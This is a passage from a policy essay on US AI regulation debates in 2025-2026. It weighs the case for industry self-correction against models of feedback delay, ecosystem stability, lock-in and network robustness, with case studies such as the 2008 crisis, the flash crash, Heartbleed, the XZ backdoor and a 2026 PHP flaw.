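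In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, put forward a framework for frontier AI. She had already called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replied that a federal framework could help consumers and companies, but only if it overrode state laws. Later that month, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent risk of catastrophe. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

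Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not end the differences between state laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an opening for a light-touch compromise because Trump can still veto a bill. California and New York require the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will soon require them to hire independent auditors.

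### Did the argument move any of these decisions?

People often justify a decision with an argument that wasn't their reason for making it. An argument is more likely to have influenced a decision if someone presented it to the decision-makers beforehand, and if the decision fits the argument even where other motives would have led to a different decision. The table applies this test to the main decisions.

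| Decision | Complexity among the official reasons? | Role of light-touch advocates | Explanation that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes the Biden order (January 2025) | No | Technology billionaires had funded his campaign | Promises to industry, competition with China |
| House passes the moratorium (May 2025) | A little, in Thierer's submission | Thierer proposed the idea and testified | Compliance costs and China, though neither required a moratorium |
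| Senate removes the moratorium (July 2025) | No | Cruz tried to save it and failed | Child safety, performers' rights, state authority |
| Trump's order against state laws (December 2025) | No | Sacks helped to promote it from inside the White House | Compliance costs, China, dislike of anti-discrimination rules |
| Controls on Anthropic and OpenAI (June 2026) | No | No visible role | National security |
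| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Partly, in the reliance on companies to correct themselves | Johnson called for self-regulation | Safety warnings for the timing, China and industry preferences for the voluntary form |

The moratorium is the best case for the argument's influence, because Thierer proposed it before Congress took it up and spoke directly to the committee concerned. But Congress left out limits on federal officials, which Thierer also wanted and which followed most clearly from his reasoning. If nobody yet knows enough to write good rules for AI, federal officials don't either. The House limited only the states, which is what lawmakers would do if they mainly wanted one set of rules for the whole country. Thierer's role is therefore better evidence that he influenced Congress than that the complexity argument did.

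The argument is even less evident in the other decisions, and some of Trump's actions contradict it. An official who believed that governments know too little to steer AI would hesitate to decide which models a company may release. In September Trump wrote that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". When Hayek argued against planning, he was criticizing this kind of confidence in one well-placed decision-maker.

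Competition with China explains more, since nearly every supporter of light-touch oversight mentions it. But it cannot explain everything, because concern about national security also leads some people to support stricter oversight. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants mandatory tests before release for that reason. A lawmaker who opposes regulation because of China must also believe that rules would slow American companies more than they would help them avoid damaging failures. Lawmakers can base that belief on the example of the internet, so the example may have had more influence than the orders suggest. Cruz has cited it since at least 2023, both in opposition and in power, which suggests he firmly believes it. But he has cited China for just as long, and the public record cannot show which argument he holds more firmly.

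Financial interest is just as hard to separate from belief. Investors who expect regulation to hurt their companies may also sincerely think that it hurts everyone, and Marc Andreessen made both arguments publicly at length. Donors' influence would explain the revocation of the Biden order well, but it would not explain 2026 as well, when some executives wanted a formal framework, Zuckerberg opposed a regulator, and the administration restricted two leading developers anyway.

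Johnson's remarks in September come closest to a self-correction argument. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down," he said. "If they want to slow it down, they should." He added that a moratorium on AI development would lose the country its edge over China. These two points are hard to reconcile. If rivalry makes it too risky for the United States to slow down, it may also make it too risky for a company whose competitors carry on. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, similarly asked whether companies preparing for the largest stock market launches in history would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense.

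Johnson could answer that companies have their own reasons for caution, since a company would lose customers and investors after a serious accident. That would be negative feedback, but it would take evidence to show whether it is strong enough. Trump instead answered "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why the executives should be trusted to regulate themselves, but the best arguments for markets, including Hayek's, do not depend on the people in them being outstanding.

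### The dispute over the internet precedent

Cruz made his fullest case for the precedent in September 2025. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that President Clinton chose light-touch oversight while Europe chose a "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach". He says the American and European Union economies were almost the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, which he credits to technology and shale oil and gas. Thierer says the digital economy accounted for about 10 percent of American output in 2022.

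The comparison is weaker than it looks. A 50 percent lead after 32 years requires growth only about 1.3 percentage points a year faster, and the American population grew much faster than Europe's over that time. Exchange rates also affect the comparison, and the European Union has gained and lost members. Cruz himself attributes part of the lead to shale. The size of the digital economy measures the industry's success, but not how much of that success came from regulatory restraint rather than American universities, venture capital or a large market with one main language.

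Cruz also exaggerates the difference in policy. Europe did adopt stricter privacy rules, but its E-Commerce Directive of 2000 barred member countries from requiring prior authorization to offer an online service. Cruz cites the preemption of state taxes as part of the American model of the 1990s, but the 1998 law paused new state taxes on internet access for three years. It did not stop states from passing other laws about the internet, so it is a poor precedent for a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

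None of this shows that restraint did harm. Companies could launch new services without asking permission, and few officials would have predicted some of the services that became most valuable. This is the part of the precedent that rests on complexity, and it supports caution about requiring a license for every new product.

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that through this restraint the government ran up a "regulatory debt", because it left online markets to laws written for other industries. They borrow the idea of technical debt, which the programmer Ward Cunningham used in 1992 to explain why his team kept rewriting its code. A quick, untidy solution lets a company ship a product sooner but makes every later feature harder to build. AI developers now train models on data from websites, social media and data brokers, run them on the cloud services of a few large companies, and reach users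 through search engines and app stores. Problems of surveillance and market concentration in those businesses therefore become problems for AI law too. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to deal with both these markets and the safety of frontier models.

Their comparison partly supports Cruz's position. Cunningham thought that some debt was a reasonable trade for a working product, and a government might have been right to hold back in 1997 even if it was wrong to keep doing so for the next 25 years. Ramzanali and Lenhart also overstate their case when they write that the United States "never regulated" the problems in these markets. Congress passed a law on children's online privacy in 1998, and the government has brought antitrust cases against large technology companies. It is also unclear whether more rules would have prevented concentration, since Europe regulated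 privacy more strictly and many of the same American companies dominate its markets.

Cruz mostly counts the companies and growth that followed regulatory restraint, while Ramzanali and Lenhart mostly count the later harms that companies did not have to pay for. Neither side estimates how the internet would have developed under different rules, which would be necessary to determine whether the benefits of restraint outweighed the harms.

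Even a clear verdict on Clinton's internet policy would apply to AI only as far as the two industries are alike. Ira Magaziner, who supervised that policy, defended restraint partly because many large companies were competing online. Far fewer can afford to build frontier models. AI developers are also warning about their own products. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, writes that industries rarely lobby for their own regulation, and that when they do, the debate about whether government needs to act should be over. Her conclusion is too hasty, because an established company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, as Vance suggested in Paris. That possibility is a reason to examine which rules the companies ask for, but it does not make their warnings false.

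## What must hold for a decentralized system to correct itself?

The case for letting AI companies regulate themselves depends on self-correction. Researchers in several fields have worked out why some systems correct themselves and others don't. Four conditions bear most directly on regulation. The stronger a correction is, the sooner it must arrive. The parts of the system must not disturb each other too much, an early lead must not keep growing by itself, and the system must withstand the kinds of failure it will actually face.

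### Timely feedback

Suppose that an industry has drifted from acceptable behaviour by an amount x, and that every month customers, courts or the companies themselves remove a fraction k of the error. If they respond to the current error, the rule is

next x = x − k · x

With k = 1.2 they overcorrect by a fifth each time, but an error of 10 still shrinks to −2, then 0.4, then −0.08. This rule is stable for any k between 0 and 2.

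Now suppose that everyone works from last month's figures:

next x = x − k · (previous x)

With the same k of 1.2, the error stays at 10 for a month because nobody has seen it yet. It then goes to −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1, and later swings to −25.5 and 33.3. At −2 the problem has almost gone, but people are still responding to the previous month's 10, so they push the error to −14. With a k of 0.25, the error falls from 10 to 7.5, 5, 3.1 and 1.9 without overshooting.

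Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, gives the general limit, which he credits to Simon Levin and Robert May and to a later proof by Kuruklis. If the information is m months old, the errors die out only if k is above 0 and below

2 cos(mπ / (2m + 1))

| Delay in months (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for k | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.13 |

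In Wiener's simplest case, the limit did not depend on the length of the delay. Here it falls as the delay grows, because an error persists until somebody removes it and late corrections pile up.

An agency that learns of problems a year late should correct them in small steps. The same limit applies to private feedback. A lawsuit may take years, and customers may not discover a flaw until long after buying a product. A large court award can therefore also be a strong response to outdated information.

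Small steps, however, leave the error in place for longer. That may be tolerable for an overpriced product, but much less so for a model that helps people break into computer networks. The alternative is to shorten the delay. A duty to report incidents promptly is a rule set in advance, but it doesn't require officials to know how an AI system should work, and it lets customers, insurers and competitors respond sooner too.

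### Limited coupling

Ecologists used to believe that complex ecosystems are stable because they are complex. In 1955 Robert MacArthur made the classic argument that a food web is more stable when it has more alternative routes for energy, as Thorne (2026) recounts in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*. In 1970 Gardner and the cyberneticist Ashby, who formulated the law of requisite variety, found in computer simulations that small random systems lost their stability when they had too many connections. Two years later Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, extended this result to large systems.

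May imagined S parts, each of which would settle down by itself after a disturbance, and then connected them at random. The symbols appear with these meanings in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025):

- S is the number of parts.
- C, the connectance, is the probability that one part directly affects another.
- σ is the typical strength of an effect (its standard deviation), here measured against the strength with which each part corrects itself. The effects average out at zero, so helpful and harmful ones balance.

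If S is large, the system almost certainly returns to balance after a small disturbance when

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly does not when the figure is above 1. Each part receives effects from about SC others. Because these effects are random, they partly cancel out, and their combined force grows with the square root of their number. The system stays stable as long as each part's self-correction is stronger than this combined force.

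With σ = 0.3 and C = 0.1, a system of 100 parts scores 0.95 and is just stable. Doubling the number of parts to 200 raises the score to 1.34 and makes the system unstable. No part has become less reliable, so inspecting each one separately would not reveal the problem.

The formula also implies that a system can have four times as many connections and remain stable if their strength is halved. Dividing the system into blocks can help too. May used Gardner and Ashby's figures to compare communities of 12 species with the same number of connections overall. When the connections ran at random through the whole community, it had almost no chance of being stable. When they ran only within three separate blocks of four species, the chance was 35 percent. This gives some support to the partitions between AI systems that Sanyal and colleagues want, although the divided community was still more likely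 to be unstable than stable.

In the 1990s, some writers described cyberspace as an ecosystem and argued that it should therefore be left alone. May's result should have worried them, because ecologists had by then spent two decades arguing about whether complexity makes ecosystems less stable. But May did not claim that rainforests are about to collapse. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes his model as a provocation, meant to make people look for "the devious strategies of nature" that keep real ecosystems stable.

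One of those strategies is to arrange connections in opposing pairs, such as predator and prey. If hares multiply, lynxes multiply too and then eat more hares, which makes the pair a small negative feedback loop. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) showed that when every connection has this form, the limit for σ√(SC) rises from 1 to about 2.75, so the system of 200 parts with a score of 1.34 becomes stable. If the pairs are instead a random mix of species that help each other and species that harm each other, the limit falls to about 0.61, and even the system of 100 parts is unstable. Two competitors form a positive feedback loop, because weakening one relieves the other, which can then weaken the first even more.

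Realistic structure does not always make a system more stable. In one set of simulations, Allesina and Tang found that the largest system with at least an even chance of being stable had 26 species with random connections and 148 with random predator-prey pairs. When they arranged the predators and prey in more realistic food webs, the maximum fell to 125 or 75, depending on the model of the web. In the 2012 version of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, they add that predator-prey systems can be stable at any size if the effects that predator and prey have on each other match closely enough in each pair.

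Thorne drops the assumption of randomness. He splits the effects between two species into a part that balances out, because one gains what the other loses, and a remainder. In the simplest version of his test, only the remainder can cause instability, and only if, across the whole system, it is stronger than the self-regulation of the weakest part. He also measures how fast a system recovers, because one stable system can take far longer than another to return to normal. A recovery that takes decades may not help people who rely on the system to correct itself.

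Some parts of an economy stabilize each other, while others amplify each other's changes. Price and supply stabilize each other, as in Hayek's tin market. Banks that lend to each other amplify each other's gains and losses, so they prosper and fail together. A safety inspector and a company stabilize each other if the inspector visits more often when the company takes more risks, and the visits make the company more careful. Oversight can therefore make a system more stable even though it adds complexity, and the advice to leave complex systems alone does not account for this.

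May's formula and its successors describe small disturbances around a state of balance, and a fast-growing industry may have no such state. Existing ecosystems have also survived a long process in which unstable arrangements disappeared. The AI industry has not been through such a process, so its survival so far is much weaker evidence that its structure is stable.

### No runaway advantage

The Pólya urn, a game named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how an early accident can have permanent effects. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. A player repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but nobody can predict at what level. After 100 draws, every number of added red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The first few draws matter most, because each added ball changes the share more when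 the urn holds few balls.

In the basic urn, the chance of drawing a colour equals its share, so a leader keeps its lead on average but does not extend it. If a company with 60 percent of a market instead wins the next customer 69 percent of the time, its share tends to rise, which makes it more likely to win the following customer, and it ends up with almost the whole market. If it wins the next customer only 55 percent of the time, its share tends to fall back. A market therefore corrects an accidental lead when the leader wins new customers at a lower rate than its current share. *A Diagnostic for Lock-in* (Kattuman and Lewis, 2007) uses the basic urn to re-examine the common claim that a slender lead puts a firm on course for monopoly.

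The economist Brian Arthur applied this mathematics to technology in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it. His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of customer who arrive in random order. One type prefers A and the other B, but both gain from choosing what earlier customers chose.

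Suppose customers choose between technologies A and B, a customer's own preference is worth 10 points, and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Once A is more than 10 users ahead, even customers who prefer B choose A, so B never gains another customer. Until one technology has that lead, the gap rises and falls at random, and it takes 121 customers on average for one to win. If A is 50 users ahead, a customer who prefers B would need a subsidy of more than 40 points to choose it. Arthur concludes that the worse technology may win, that nobody can predict the winner, and that small taxes or subsidies cannot reverse the outcome. His published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adds that expectations can make lock-in more likely, because customers favor the technology they expect to win.

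Regulators can intervene most easily at the start, when they know least about which technology should win. The model therefore gives more support to measures that keep customers free to switch than to choosing a winner.

### The case against Microsoft

Arthur worked at the Santa Fe Institute, whose research Kevin Kelly had used to argue for governing from the bottom up. In *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (1996), Arthur described three sources of lock-in in high technology. Development costs far more than copying, so costs per customer fall as sales grow. The first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million, and each later one cost $3. Many products are also more useful when other people have them, and customers invest time in learning to use them. Computer professionals derided Microsoft's operating system DOS, but it won the market after a deal with IBM. Companies used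 the theory to guide strategy. Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems, said Sun launched the programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

Lawyers also used the argument about increasing returns. In July 1994 the Justice Department filed a complaint against Microsoft together with a proposed settlement. Reback, Creighton and colleagues (1995) opposed the settlement in a memorandum to the court, with economic arguments prepared in consultation with Arthur and another economist, Garth Saloner. Markets with increasing returns can "tip" towards whichever product gets ahead. Unfair conduct can therefore do far more damage there than in an ordinary market, according to a brief in the case quoted in Stanford University's *Network Externalities and "Lock-In"*.

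The government's own expert, the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, agreed that software has increasing returns and natural barriers to entry, as Stanford University's *Increasing Returns to Scale in the Software Industry* shows. But in his declaration, which the Department of Justice has published, he defended the settlement because it would open the most important route to customers, the companies that sell computers with an operating system installed. Both sides accepted the theory of increasing returns but disagreed about the remedy. Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve the settlement in February 1995, according to The Sedona Conference, but an appeals court overruled him.

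The government sued again in 1998, over Microsoft's efforts to shut out the web browser Netscape. A judge ordered the company broken up in 2000. An appeals court reversed that order the next year but upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. In *Law and Economics of Microsoft vs. U.S. Department of Justice*, Radke finds that Arthur's theory strongly influenced how the courts assessed the company's power.

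In *Dismal Science Fictions*, a paper for the Cato Institute, Liebowitz and Margolis objected that theories of lock-in leave out important elements of real markets. They had already disputed the favourite example, the QWERTY keyboard, by questioning the evidence that another layout is faster. Kelly took a position in between. In *Increasing Returns*, he cited Arthur but argued that the winners in network markets give customers lower prices and better service, at least in the short term. He conceded that customers would have reason to complain if competitors disappeared.

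Arthur himself wrote that lock-in "is not forever". It lasts only as long as a wave of technology, though a newcomer often has to be two or three times better to dislodge the leader. The web and the smartphone later weakened Microsoft's hold on computing, as he would have expected. It is unclear how much the antitrust cases helped by giving newer companies room to grow.

### Is AI locking in?

Arthur's three mechanisms apply unevenly to AI. Training a frontier model is expensive, which favours large companies. But every answer uses computing power, so the cost of serving one more customer does not fall almost to zero as it did for Windows. A chatbot, unlike a telephone, is useful even if nobody else has one. Businesses build their software and working habits around a particular model, but they can instruct a rival model in the same ordinary language.

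The market for models has not locked in to one company so far. OpenAI had a large early lead in public attention with ChatGPT, yet several companies are still close at the frontier in late 2026, and developers who let anyone download their models are some months behind. The evidence for lock-in is stronger in the concentrated markets around the models, such as chips, cloud computing and app stores.

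A September 2025 ruling against Google reflects both sides. Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google held an illegal monopoly in internet search, wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, and he declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser. But he barred exclusive distribution contracts for both its search engine and its AI app, Gemini, to keep Google from using the same methods to win the generative AI market.

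AI could also develop a mechanism missing from Arthur's list. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones. If the best model gives its owner a large enough advantage in building its successor, a small lead could grow without help from customers, as Yudkowsky argued against Hanson.

Competition between companies does not rule out lock-in to a technology, either. In Arthur's original model, nobody owns the technologies, so one can become locked in without a monopolist. Ten AI companies could compete fiercely while all using a method that makes their systems difficult to inspect, because the tools, training and specialized chips all suit that method. A company that tried a safer design would have to give up those advantages, and customers might not pay extra for the added safety.

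### Tolerance of the right failures

Decentralized networks have a reputation for surviving damage. In 2000, the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási found a precise version of this in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In one, every point had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called "scale-free", most points had very few links and a handful had very many. They removed points and measured the average length of the shortest route between the remaining points.

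Removing 5 percent of the points at random had no effect on route lengths in the scale-free network, because nearly all of the removed points had few links. Removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled the average route length. Albert and colleagues then tested a map of the internet with 6,209 points. Removing 2.5 percent at random again had no effect, but removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled the average route length. They concluded that the internet withstands random failures well but is vulnerable to targeted attacks.

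Doyle, Alderson and colleagues replied in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (2005) that the real network of routers, the machines that pass data along, looks nothing like the scale-free model. A router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones. Engineers therefore use routers with a few very fast links in the core and put those with many links at the edge, where losing one cuts off only local users. Doyle and colleagues built two toy networks whose routers had the same numbers of links but were arranged differently. The one designed like the real internet could carry more than a hundred times as much traffic as the scale-free one, and it withstood targeted attacks much better.

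The two groups studied slightly different things, since each point on the earlier internet map stood for a whole network under one operator rather than a single router. But the reply shows that counting connections is not enough, because what the parts do and who arranged them also matter.

Doyle and colleagues traced the internet's resilience to its protocols, the technical rules that every component must obey, and to several layers of feedback that route traffic around damage. The internet thus shows how a few strict rules set in advance can leave users and companies free to do almost anything, but it is a poor example of order without rules.

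The internet routes around a component that "fails off", meaning it stops working. Its main weakness is a component that "fails on", meaning it keeps running but does the wrong thing, as when a worm takes over a computer and uses it to attack others. The network then delivers the harmful traffic as efficiently as any other.

If one AI developer goes bankrupt or its service breaks down, customers can move to another, so having many developers helps. But if a widely used model keeps running while it gives subtly wrong advice or helps hackers, its customers may have no reason to leave, and having other models available does not stop the damage. Someone has to detect the fault and be able to shut the model down.

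Ruhl's *Managing Systemic Risk in Legal Systems* (2014) applies the idea of "robust yet fragile" systems to law. It argues that measures meant to prevent failure add complexity, which creates new ways for failures to cascade. Its main case is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but Ruhl does not treat every disaster as proof of bad regulation, since the same rules may have prevented other spills. His argument supports simple safeguards that do not all depend on one another.

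### A checklist for real cases

Nobody can measure σ for the banking system or k for the AI industry, so the formulas cannot score real cases, but they do suggest what to look for. A system that fails one of these tests needs some help, which may be as modest as a reporting duty or a right for customers to take their data elsewhere. Failing a test does not mean a particular regulator would do better, and the same tests apply to any agency that might step in.

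| Condition | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Someone responds | Do the people who could fix an error notice it and have a reason to act? | The harm falls on outsiders, or the company can keep it secret |
| Timely feedback | How old is the information when people act on it, and how strongly do they react? | Long inaction, then a drastic response to a problem that has changed |
| Limited coupling | How many others does a failure reach, and do they dampen it or pass it on? | Many organizations depend on the same supplier or model |
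| No runaway advantage | Does a lead make the next customer easier to win, and can customers leave cheaply? | A rival has to be several times better to gain a foothold |
| The right failures | Do parts fail by stopping or by continuing to do harm, and does anyone attack them on purpose? | Backups exist, but nobody can quickly find and stop a faulty part |

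## How well have markets and the internet corrected themselves?

Volunteers usually remove obvious vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, stayed in the code for more than fourteen years. Both projects rely heavily on volunteers and neither has a strong central authority, so decentralization alone cannot explain the difference. How soon somebody notices an error matters more, as does whether that person can fix it and has a reason to.

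### Banks before 2008

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, had long argued that banks control their risks better than officials could, because their own money is at stake. He was relying on negative feedback. If a bank takes too many risks, lenders should charge it more or refuse to lend until it becomes more careful. On 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, he told a House committee that this had not happened. *Greenspan Concedes Error on Regulation* (Andrews, 2008) describes him as "humbled", and the TV station ABC13 quotes him as saying he had found "a flaw in the model".

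The feedback had failed at several points. Many mortgage lenders quickly sold their loans to investors, so they lost little when borrowers defaulted. The investors relied on ratings from agencies that the sellers paid. While house prices rose, borrowers in trouble could refinance or sell, which hid bad loans. When prices fell, lenders cut off sound borrowers along with unsound ones, and American unemployment doubled to 10 percent. Markets responded to the error years late and far too strongly. Even Greenspan thought banks needed public support, such as the $700 billion Congress had just approved, according to Reuters' *Former Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan says he's "shocked"*.

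Greenspan admitted to being only "partially" wrong to have resisted regulating some securities. A regulator offers little protection if the person in charge expects the market to correct itself. The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, complained that the Federal Reserve had the authority to stop irresponsible mortgage lending and that Greenspan had rejected pleas to use it, HousingWire reports.

Defenders of markets can reasonably reply that regulators helped cause the disaster, as Jeffrey Friedman and Wladimir Kraus argue in *Engineering the Financial Crisis* (2011). Official rules let banks hold highly rated mortgage securities with less of their shareholders' money at stake than ordinary loans required, so many banks bought the same securities. Hayek might have made this objection too, because one mistaken rule led many banks into the same error. But it doesn't vindicate Greenspan's expectation,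 because banks that looked after their own interests should have noticed that the securities were riskier than the rules assumed.

In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and Robert May, the ecologist who had shown that large random systems tend to be unstable, also warned about uniformity. If banks all diversify in the same way, each can become safer while the system becomes more dangerous.

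Diversification can make each bank safer while making it more likely that banks fail together, as an invented example shows. There are two kinds of loan. Each year, each kind independently has an 8 percent chance of costing its holder 4 and a 2 percent chance of costing 10. A bank fails if it loses 3 or more. If two banks each hold a different kind, each has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1 percent. If both banks instead split their money equally between the two kinds, a small loss on one kind costs each bank only 2, which it survives, and each bank's chance of failing falls to 4.6 percent. But because the banks now hold the same loans, they fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1 to 4.6 percent. An inspector who looked at each bank separately would see that its own risk had fallen but miss the increased risk of both failing.

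Haldane and May recommended larger buffers of capital and cash, especially for the biggest and best-connected banks, and more separation between parts of the system. The physicist Neil Johnson objected in the same issue of *Nature* that proposing policy by analogy is risky. Banks do differ from species, because a bank can anticipate a new rule and rearrange its business around it.

### The flash crash

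The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was over in less than half an hour. The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed it in a joint report. Prices were already falling on bad news from Europe when a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 "E-Minis", futures contracts on a leading share index. They were worth over $4 billion, according to Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*. The program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. That afternoon, in New York time:

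- **2:32.** The program starts selling. High-speed traders are among the first buyers.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** The high-speed traders begin to sell too, and the price falls about 3 percent in four minutes.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** These traders pass contracts back and forth among themselves. They trade more than 27,000 but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent in fifteen seconds.
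- **2:45:28.** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halts trading in E-Minis for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise.
- **2:51.** The program stops selling.
- **3:00.** Most shares are back near their earlier prices.

A program that sells faster when trading volume rises works well if high volume means many willing buyers. Here the volume came largely from traders passing on the same contracts, and the program sold faster in response. By a rough calculation, this would become a runaway loop if each contract the program sold changed hands more than about ten further times within a minute, because its sales would then generate more volume than had prompted them.

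The program kept selling after the five-second halt. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so more than half of the order was still to come, and the market absorbed it while prices rose. The halt interrupted the trading loop and gave buyers time to return.

A single recovery after a pause does not prove that the pause caused it, but individual shares offer a partial comparison because no common halt covered them across all exchanges. Many kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

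The futures market therefore probably recovered quickly because of a rule that a private exchange had written in advance. In June, regulators introduced a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. An advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

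Understanding the crash took much longer than stopping it. The regulators released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

### Do enough people read the code?

The programmer Eric Raymond made a version of the self-correction argument for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

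The internet was slow to correct Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. OpenSSL had a feature that let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive roughly that much data from the server's memory, which could include passwords. The flaw was in public releases from March 2012 until April 2014, when a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it. Anyone could have read the code during those two years, but few people had a reason to. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

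Many website operators acted fast once they knew about the Heartbleed flaw. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24 to 55 percent of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable. Two days after the announcement, 11 percent still were. Progress then slowed, so the researchers ran an experiment with about 150,000 computers that still had the flaw. They emailed warnings to some of the operators and waited to contact the others. The warnings increased repairs by nearly 50 percent.

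Heartbleed was an accident, but the backdoor in XZ, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, was a deliberate attack that exploited volunteer review. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work from 2021, while other accounts, probably belonging to the same people, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with hidden code that could have let its makers into a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should, and traced the cause. He announced the backdoor on 29 March, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the release. Open code helped him investigate, but he had not been looking for a backdoor, and he said that finding it had taken a lot of coincidences.

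### PHP: noticed in 2024, fixed in 2026

The most serious PHP flaw of October 2026 shows that noticing an error is not enough. If a request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, which let an attacker run code on the server. The flaw affects versions as far back as PHP 5.4.0, from 2012, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

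The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay in fixing a security flaw "a structural failure". A developer saw the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing a different problem from an outside audit. The security team worked out several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many outside extensions. The team decided by consensus and feared shipping the wrong fix. Since nobody knew a practical way to exploit the flaw, work stalled and restarted for months.

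AI-assisted audits ended the delay. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported the same underlying problem, and Calif showed that attackers could exploit it. The Foundation then made the fix its top priority and planned a release for 22 October.

The secret held until two days before. On the afternoon of 20 October, the reference numbers of this flaw and a related one began circulating online with an exaggerated severity score (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Early the next day the software distributor Chainguard shipped the fix before anyone else, which let attackers study it while other users were still waiting, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the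 decision, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports do not hold up. PHP released its patches later that day.

Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, and many operators spent release day working out whether they used PHP at all, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Constantin's *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and that Japanese banks did the same. By 26 October one laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attempted attacks, but nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organization, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers he had deliberately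 made easy to exploit.

So far, most of the known disruption has come from precautions. Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. The low number of known break-ins isn't enough to tell, because the patches and shutdowns may have prevented some, and the flaw also turned out to be harder to exploit than experts had feared.

The correction is also incomplete. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched seven more critical flaws on 19 November, including one that an October patch had not fully fixed. Greig reports an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch, since many run versions that PHP no longer supports.

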